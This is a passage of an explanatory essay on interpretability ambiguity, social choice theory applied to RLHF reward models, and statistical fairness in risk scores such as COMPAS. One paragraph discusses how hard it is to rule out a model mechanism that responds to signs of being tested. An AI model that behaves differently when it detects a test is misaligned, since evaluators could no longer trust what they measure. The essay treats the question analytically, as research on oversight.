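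They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where changing the neurons had the same effect as changing an algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. By these criteria, the network uses both algorithms, in many places.

When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

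This differs from the problem of inferring goals. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in the network, so they had all the evidence about what it computes. The ambiguity arises because too many summaries of the same computation meet their criteria. For instance, a circuit only has to give the right outputs when the rest of the network is removed, which is again a test of behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, traces part of the problem to redundancy. Suppose that two components, A and B, carry the same signal, and the output is on if either is on. Either component alone reproduces the behaviour, which gives us two explanations. Both are as small as possible, so we can't choose between them by preferring smaller circuits. But if the output stays on when we switch off A alone, and also when we switch off B alone, we know that neither explanation is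 complete. More targeted experiments can therefore remove some of the ambiguity that remains when we judge explanations by their simplicity.

Non-unique circuits also occur in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

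As with rewards, whether this matters for safety depends on the question. If a hundred circuits fit and all of them show that a model recalls a fact in the same way, it doesn't matter which one a researcher reports. But if only some contain a mechanism that responds to signs of a test, she still doesn't know whether the model has that mechanism.

Some claims also don't require a unique explanation. He and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random starting point. All six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate on a task about which person a sentence refers to. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, components that move information between words, while each of the others needed two. The claim that some pair of heads is enough is true even if several different pairs would each be enough. In larger language models,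 with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested about circuits.

The claims that matter most for alignment are harder to confirm in this way. A researcher can show that some pair of attention heads is enough by finding one such pair, but to show that nothing in a model responds to signs that it is being tested, she has to rule out every component, every combination of components and every possible sign.

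## Combining many people's rankings into one

People want different things, so even if observers could learn exactly what each person wants, an AI system that serves many people would still need a way to combine their preferences into one set of goals. Social choice theory studies rules for doing this. Its best-known result is Arrow's theorem, the standard example of a pivotal-voter proof.

### The Condorcet cycle

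In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority voting can contradict itself. Suppose three voters rank three options:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

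### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a finite number of voters each rank the same finite list of at least three options, with ties allowed. A rule turns their ballots into a collective ranking, which may also contain ties. Arrow's conditions are:

- **Unrestricted ballots:** the rule gives a result for every possible set of rankings.
- **Transitivity:** if the group ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z.
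- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks x above y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter such that, for every pair, the group ranks x above y whenever that voter does.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. The least familiar, independence, requires that if no voter changes how they rank x against y, the group's ranking of x against y stays the same, even if voters change where they rank z.

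### Finding the pivotal voter

The proof below is the first in Geanakoplos's (2005) *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. It begins with the lemma that, for any option b, if every voter ranks b first or last, the group also ranks b first or last, even if the voters are evenly split.

Suppose instead that the group ranks some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as another option c. Let every voter move c above a. Since b is first or last on every ballot, the voters can do this without changing how they rank b against a or c. By independence, the group still ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. By transitivity, it ranks a at least as high as c. But every voter has c above a, so by unanimity the group must rank c above a, which is a contradiction.

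Next, suppose every voter ranks b last. By unanimity, the group does too. The voters then move b from last place to first, one at a time. Once they have all done so, the group ranks b first, again by unanimity. Some voter's move must therefore change the group's ranking of b, and by the lemma, b then goes directly from last to first. Call this pivotal voter n.

To show that n is a dictator, we compare three sets of ballots:

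| | Voters before n | Voter n | Voters after n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | b first | b last | b last |
| Set 2 | b first | b first | b last |
| Set 3 | b first | a above b above c | b last |

In set 3, everyone except n may order a and c as they like. Each voter orders a and b as in set 1, where the group put b last, so the group ranks a above b. Each voter orders b and c as in set 2, where the group put b first, so the group ranks b above c and, by transitivity, a above c. This holds however the other voters order a and c, and by independence the position of b doesn't affect it. So the group ranks a above c whenever n does, for any a and c other than b.

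That leaves the pairs that include b, such as a and b. The same argument with c in place of b gives a voter who decides between a and b. This voter must be n, because n alone changed the group's ranking of a and b between sets 1 and 2, and n could not have done that if someone else decided the pair. So n decides every pair.

If voters change their ballots one at a time and the result changes, some voter's change must have altered it, and that voter is pivotal. With five voters and majority voting, the third person to move b is pivotal, so who is pivotal depends on the order in which they move it. Under Arrow's conditions, however, the same person is pivotal in every order and for every option.

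### How other rules escape the proof

Majority voting violates transitivity, so the proof fails for it at set 3. With three voters, the second is pivotal. Suppose the ballots in set 3 again form the Condorcet cycle, with the first voter ranking b > c > a, the second a > b > c and the third c > a > b. Majorities rank a above b and b above c, as the proof requires, but a majority also ranks c above a.

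The Borda count gives an option one point for every option below it on each ballot. The resulting group ranking is always transitive, but the method violates independence, so the lemma fails. Suppose one voter's ballot is b, a, c and another's is a, c, b. Then a gets 3 points, b gets 2 and c gets 1, which puts b in the middle although both voters put it at an extreme. If both voters now move c above a, as in the proof, c gets 3 points, b gets 2 and a gets 1. The group now ranks b above a, although neither voter has changed how they rank those two.

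A third way out is to restrict the ballots. Suppose the options lie on a line from left to right, and each voter prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters, they make majority voting transitive. The proof fails because it relies on ballots that this restriction rules out. For example, a voter who puts the leftmost option first can't rank the rightmost option above the centre one.

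Giving up independence leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated for having the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The three pairwise majorities form a cycle, and a third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest one, A's win over B, so B wins.

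### When voters gain by lying

Two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A could make B win the Borda count by falsely putting C last, which would drop C to 23 points and leave B at 24. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that this kind of problem is nearly unavoidable. If a rule picks a single winner from any set of strict rankings, at least three options can win, and no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship.

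The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem can be derived from Arrow's theorem. Given a voting rule under which no voter gains by lying, we use it to build a collective ranking. To compare a and b, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. This comparison satisfies independence. Suppose voters rearrange their other options, one voter at a time, and one voter's change flips the winner from a to b. If this voter prefers b, they would gain by submitting the second ballot when the first was true. If they prefer a, they would gain by submitting the first when the second was true. Both cases contradict the assumption that no voter gains by lying, so the winner cannot flip. Similar arguments establish unanimity and transitivity, and Arrow's theorem then implies that one voter is a dictator. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) derives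 the theorem as a corollary of Arrow's in a form that a computer can check.

### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences into one set of scores.

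Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to this process and concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI democratically. However, Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all five of its conditions, though many meet four, and isn't about uniqueness. To show how rules can disagree, Mishra gives an example in which 30 per cent of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, 45 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, and 25 per cent rank them Z, X, Y. Y has the most first places, but X beats Y in a runoff. Mishra doesn't mention that these rankings form a Condorcet cycle, in which 55 per cent prefer X to Y, 75 per cent prefer Y to Z and 70 per cent prefer Z to X.

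Most of Arrow's conditions fit RLHF. A reward model's ranking is transitive because its scores are numbers, developers can't rule out many rankings in advance, and nobody wants one labeller to decide everything. The remaining conditions are independence and unanimity. Conitzer and colleagues say independence is the condition to weaken, because otherwise the rule has to give some people dictatorial or veto powers.

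The case against a dictator is weaker when the voters aren't people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as the voters, each ranking the possible responses. The rankings of three principles can form a Condorcet cycle, just as those of three people can. But a principle that always overrides the others, such as a ban on helping to build weapons, may be what the developers want.

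### How a reward model counts votes

The standard way to train a reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer response y to response z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(y) is the score of response y. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if people disagree, these scores rank responses by the Borda count.

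The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set it out in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the likelihood. For each response y, this gives

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of people who prefer y to z,

where both averages are over the responses z that y might be compared with. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

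The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. With the three voters in the Condorcet cycle, every option wins half of its comparisons on average, so all three options get the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on each pair, although the voters split two to one.

Developers often have several people label the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that this apparent data cleaning changes the voting rule that training follows to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes.

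Since the Borda count rewards some dishonest ballots, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid labellers who never use the product may not care enough to misreport. The risk is greater when feedback comes from users who want the system to take their side on a political question.

### Whether to demand independence

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response A to response B. A reward model trained on this pair gives A the higher score. Now add B′, a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which everyone ranks just below B. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with both B and B′. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B′, an average of 70 per cent. B therefore gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

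An election has a fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF a language model usually generates the candidate responses, often with many variants of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of variants reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer. Someone who controls the sample could also promote an answer by adding poor copies of it.

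Full independence rules this out, but it also discards useful information. Suppose there are 100 responses to rank, and 51 people put A just above B while 49 people put B first and A last. The second group probably cares more about the choice. A rule that satisfies independence must treat this case like any other 51–49 split in which the same people are on each side. In 2025, the economist Eric Maskin proposed a weaker condition, under which the group's ranking of A and B may also depend on how many options each voter puts between them. He showed that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition, Arrow's other conditions and a few more.

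Independence limits how people's opinions about other responses may affect the result, but it allows any evidence about what they think of A and B. A reward model can therefore learn about A and B from comparisons of other responses, as it must, because nobody will ever compare most pairs directly.

Robustness to near-copies is therefore a more reasonable requirement for a reward model than full independence. Halpern and colleagues report a method by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores, as long as people react similarly to similar responses. The spelling mistake breaks this assumption if everyone notices it. The results also depend on how developers choose to measure similarity.

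### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count never violates unanimity, but a real reward model calculates scores from features of the responses, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied reward models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that when such a model is trained with any of the usual loss functions, including Bradley–Terry's, it sometimes ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it.

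Their construction is easier to follow with some numbers. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and there are three main responses:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Sixty per cent of people give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4, so they rank the responses a, b, c. The other 40 per cent give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0, so they rank them c, b, a. Each response also has a near-copy. The copy of c, called c′, has 0.01 less detail and 0.005 more warmth. Everyone prefers c′ to c, the first group because it is warmer and the second because it is less detailed.

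In the main comparisons, people split 60–40 between a and b and also between b and c, so the best fit makes the two score gaps equal. A positive weight on detail does this by itself, which leaves the weight on warmth close to zero. The learned reward model therefore ranks c above c′, even though both groups prefer c′. Its weights are a compromise between the groups and reflect neither group's reason for that preference.

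The same example violates a second condition, pairwise majority consistency. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model can produce it, this condition requires the model to do so. Here 60 per cent of people have the same ranking, but the reward model returns a different one.

Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result concerns one family of training methods. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it chooses the response with the most majority wins among those the reward model can put there without overruling a unanimous preference. Any rule for these reward models that uses only majority preferences fails, because it treats a bare majority the same as a unanimous one.

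It's unclear how often the problem occurs in practice. Halpern and colleagues note that perfect unanimity is rare and that developers often train the features along with the weights. Later work, however, extended the result to richer reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than standard training does, on both artificial and real preference data.

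### Cycles among many responses

A reward model's scores can match the majority preference on every pair of responses only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that if there are no ties, such scores exist whenever there is no cycle. They also showed that when at least three labellers each rank the responses partly at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

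This is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem requires only one cycle somewhere among all the responses. A cycle among three bad answers does no harm if the language model never gives any of them. A more relevant result is that, with three labellers, the chance that some response beats every other by a majority falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so there is often no clear winner.

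Both results assume that labellers draw their rankings independently, and the second also assumes that the responses don't differ too much in underlying quality. People tend to agree that a correct answer to a sum is better than a wrong one, however many wrong answers there are. Cycles seem more likely on questions of taste or politics, but Liu and colleagues' theorems are about random rankings and can't show how common cycles are in real preference data.

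### Asking how much people care

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If people give ratings instead, we can rank options by their average rating. The comparison of A and B then depends only on the ratings of A and B, the result is transitive, and nobody is a dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this method out, but averaging assumes that a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another.

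Averaging ratings also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 brings it down to 4, closer to what the evaluator wants. Taking the median prevents this, since the median is 6 either way. With the median, nobody can gain by lying if people only want the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because such preferences are single-peaked. A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far the lowest and highest ratings are from the middle.

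The comparisons used in RLHF contain much less information. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point from a response that mentions the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the reward model learns to favour leaving it out because most people prefer that.

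Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't always reveal which response has the higher average value. Their proof is another underdetermination argument, in which two populations give the same answers but differ in how much they care. They also caution that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide the outcome.

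Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to collect better evidence. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel. If developers knew these preferences, finding the best compromise could be fairly easy. For reward models of the kind Ge and colleagues studied, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that maximizing total welfare is a linear optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

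### Choosing at random

In the Condorcet cycle, a fair way to decide is to choose each option with probability one third. A maximal lottery generalizes this. It assigns probabilities to the options so that, if we draw one option from it and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many voters prefer the first as prefer the second. If some option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it.

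*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms, citing a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. Their theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it doesn't require collective preferences between lotteries to be transitive.

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback. They train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, rather than to score each response. They then train a language model to do well in these comparisons against any other language model. Liu and colleagues proved that the resulting language model varies its responses exactly when no response beats all the others by a majority. RLHF without any restraint on optimization tends to settle on one response in either case.

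Random choice also limits how much value is lost by not knowing how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues report a comparison by Paul Gölz and others, which uses the ratio of the best response's average value to the average value a method delivers. Let η be a number that is larger when people more reliably choose the response they value more. For large η, the worst-case ratio is at least about η for RLHF and at most about η/2 for Nash learning. Apart from small corrections, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio than Nash learning.

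A drawback of maximal lotteries is that the same question can get different answers. This may be welcome when someone asks for a poem, and it is often defensible when they ask for a political opinion, but a patient asking for medical advice could reasonably object that the answer depended on chance. Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can still change the probabilities, however similar they are.

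### Several models in place of one

Mishra recommends building AI systems for particular groups instead of a single system for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. If each person has their own model, Arrow's theorem is no obstacle, because letting one person's preferences decide everything (a dictatorship, in Arrow's terms) is harmless when the model serves only that person. A model for a group still has to combine its members' preferences, though this is easier if they mostly agree.

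Mishra's main argument for separate models relies on a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule for choosing an option can both respect unanimity and give two people the right to decide one private matter each. Mishra's example has three possible statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it isn't, and (3) it's complicated. One person ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the second person decide between 2 and 3, and notes that both prefer 3 to 1. These two conditions don't conflict, because the ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies both. The contradiction appears only if the first person also decides between 1 and 2. Then the first person's right rules out 2, the second person's right rules out 3, and unanimity rules out 1, so no statement can be chosen.

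Separate models would let each person hear the statement they prefer. This resolves the conflict if they care only about their own chatbot, but not if the first person also objects to what the second person's chatbot says about the party. Sen's theorem depends on such preferences about what is supposed to be someone else's business. Sometimes the objection is justified. If one group's model helps its users make weapons, other people have good reason to care, and the groups need a common rule.

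## Equal error rates and calibrated risk scores

A rule applied to everyone can still treat one group worse than another if it makes more mistakes about that group's members. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure this kind of unfairness, and two theorems published in 2016 and 2017 show that some of the most appealing measures conflict. Both proofs follow the base-rate averaging pattern and need only simple arithmetic.

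### The COMPAS dispute

Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool from the company Northpointe, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts, where "reoffended" means a new arrest and "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more out of 10:

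| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with that rating reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also defended COMPAS, on the grounds that each score corresponded to roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

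ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same counts by different totals, and the resulting percentages are easy to confuse. The 45 per cent is a share of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but ProPublica's reply to Northpointe described it as a share of those rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37 per cent of black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. The sentencer knows the rating and wants to know how often it is right, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be rated higher risk anyway.

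### One total, counted in two ways

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that both points of view can't be satisfied in general. In their model, everyone gets a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the person is "positive", for example that they will reoffend. They consider three requirements:

- **Calibration within groups:** the scores are calibrated in each group separately.
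- **Balance for the positive class:** positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** negative people have the same average score in both groups.

No method of scoring meets all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

To prove it, we work out a group's average score in two ways. Suppose 200 people in the group have a score of 0.3. Their scores add up to 60, and by calibration 60 of them are positive. The same holds for every other score, so the group's total score equals its number of positive people, and its average score equals its base rate p. But we can also calculate the average from the positive people, whose average score is y, and the negative people, whose average score is x. This gives

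p = py + (1 − p)x.

If y is less than 1, we can rearrange this as

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

The two balance requirements make x and y the same in both groups, so the left side is the same too. The right side is the odds of being positive, which differ if the base rates differ. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the first group needs x = 1 − y and the second needs x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

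The proof works for any two groups with different base rates, so it doesn't require constructing an unusual example, as the proof of Rice's theorem does. It also contains no self-reference and doesn't depend on a hidden fact that the evidence leaves open. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the scorer knows exactly what share of the people with each set of characteristics are positive.

Using information about group membership doesn't help, and neither does ignoring it or assigning some scores at random. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the result also applies to human decision-makers, so a court can't avoid it by replacing COMPAS with a judge's estimates.

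When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three requirements. This case is degenerate because the score does not distinguish between individuals.

### Errors at a cut-off

Decisions such as whether to release someone before trial usually require a cut-off, above which the tool flags a person. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the corresponding result for flags. It uses three quantities:

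- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative people whom the tool flags.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of positive people whom it misses.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are positive.

As a share of the whole group, the flagged positive people make up p(1 − FNR) and the flagged negative people make up (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged negative people for every flagged positive one. So

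FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPRs) must differ, unless the tool never flags a negative person or never flags a positive one. Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, the tool flags 400 of the 500 positive people and 100 of the 500 negative ones, so the FPR is 0.20. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.2, it flags 160 of the 200 positive people and 40 of the 800 negative ones, so the FPR is 0.05.

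A designer can choose which of the three quantities to leave unequal:

| Equal in both groups | Unequal | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR | 20% | 5% |
| FPR 20%, FNR 20% | PPV | 80% | 50% |
| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | FNR | 80% | 20% |

In Broward County, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as it had for black defendants, its false positive rate would have been 45 per cent for black defendants and 27 per cent for white defendants. The gap would have narrowed only from 21 percentage points to 17.

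Chouldechova shows why such a gap matters by considering a simple policy that gives every flagged defendant a longer sentence. If the extra time is a year and the gap is 21 points, black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not reoffend.

The measured base rates may also be wrong. They are based on arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate that group's rate of offending relative to the other's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found an error in ProPublica's data processing that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because analysts calculate these separately for people who reoffended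 and people who didn't.

### How the conflict shrinks

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a scoring method can come close to meeting all three requirements only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The equation from their proof shows how the conflict shrinks. If calibration and balance for the positive class hold exactly, the average scores of negative people in the two groups differ by

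(1 − y) · (p₁/(1 − p₁) − p₂/(1 − p₂)).

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and y = 0.7, the difference is about 0.23. If better prediction raises y to 0.9, the difference falls to about 0.08. If y stays at 0.7 but the second base rate is 0.45, it falls to about 0.05.

When two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the ratio between their false positive rates equals the ratio of their base-rate odds, however accurate the tool is. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a tool with a PPV of 98 per cent and an FNR of 2 per cent has false positive rates of 2 and 0.5 per cent. It wrongly flags far fewer people than the tool in the earlier example, but a negative person in the first group is still four times as likely as one in the second to be one of them. ProPublica's best-known finding was also a ratio: among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to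 get a higher-risk rating.

### Settling for nearly equal

In practice, few people insist that rates be exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to count the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, in whole percentages, that two groups can have. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 when the rates had to be equal to 199,314 when each could differ by up to 10 percentage points. They concluded that a margin of 5 points can be enough when base rates are up to 10 points apart, and sometimes up to 20.

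This is compatible with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because base rates 10 points apart are nearly equal. In Broward County they were 12 points apart, and the identity still permits the following rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 65% | 60% |
| FNR | 50% | 45% |
| FPR | 29% | 24% |

The two figures in each of the three pairs are within 5 points of each other. The tool would classify 60 per cent of black defendants and 68 per cent of white defendants correctly, compared with 64 and 67 per cent for COMPAS. The difference in base rates therefore didn't force disparities as large as those ProPublica found. But reducing them might require a different cut-off for each race, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

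Bell and colleagues also looked for acceptable selections of people in five real datasets. They tried 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race, and found at least one acceptable selection in 29 of them. One of the three failures concerned results in a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural students and 9 per cent for urban ones. A task about travel times in New York had acceptable selections even though the gap in base rates between racial groups was slightly wider, ranging from 49 to 69 per cent.

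One possible reason is that the identity depends on the odds, which differed by a factor of about 4 in the German exam and 2.4 in the travel data. The share of people selected also matters. In a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, solutions existed if the tool selected only 5 to 10 per cent of people. When a tool selects very few people, its false positive rates tend to be low in every group, which makes a margin in percentage points easier to meet.

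The search used the actual outcomes, which no predictor has in advance, so it shows that acceptable selections exist but not that a trained model could find them. Bell and colleagues leave that question open. They also point out that dividing people more finely, for example by both race and sex, usually widens the largest gap in base rates and never narrows it.

They also derive a formula for a version that uses overall accuracy instead of PPV. That version is much less demanding, and its requirements can all be met exactly at the same time. For example, a tool that is wrong about 20 per cent of positive people and 20 per cent of negative people in every group is 80 per cent accurate in each group, whatever the base rates.

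### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the conflicting requirements aren't requirements of fairness at all. He imagines that everyone receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm takes no account of the room. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

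| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of those who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. It violates even equal PPV, Northpointe's criterion, which shows that equal PPV is not the same as calibration. Since the algorithm is plainly fair, he concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness.

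The base rates are equal here, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues allows a score that is both calibrated and balanced. But the algorithm has less information about how the coins will land in room B than in room A. To equalize the average scores, it would have to discard some of its information about the people in room A.

If Hedden is right, the theorem doesn't show that unfairness is inevitable, because a calibrated score can violate the balance requirements without being unfair. He doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness. On ProPublica's data, a score of 0.51 for every black defendant and 0.39 for every white defendant would be calibrated within both groups, even though it would depend only on race.

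Calibration can require using group membership. Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each with an unlabelled coin. Every coin in room A lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and every coin in room B 30 per cent. Scores can then be calibrated only if they are based on a person's room. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden is inclined to drop the blindness requirement.

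He also acknowledges that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and has been a basis for oppression. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply in which she and her colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

With people, unlike coins, developers choose what to measure. A questionnaire might predict reoffending well for one group and badly for another, and its scores could still be calibrated for both. The second group would then face more errors, as in room B, but better questions might reduce them. Unequal error rates are therefore worth investigating even if fairness doesn't strictly require equal rates.

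Hedden also separates predictions from the decisions that people base on them. If an accurate score leads to unjust results, the best remedy may be to change the decision or the social conditions behind the different base rates. He recognizes that such changes may be politically impossible, in which case it can be right to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of the harm it does.

All eleven criteria compare groups, so a tool that is equally bad for everyone can meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also includes in the debate complaints that don't depend on comparisons. About four in ten of the defendants COMPAS rated higher risk didn't reoffend, and they could object to their rating even if that figure were the same for every group.

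### Flagging misuse of an AI system

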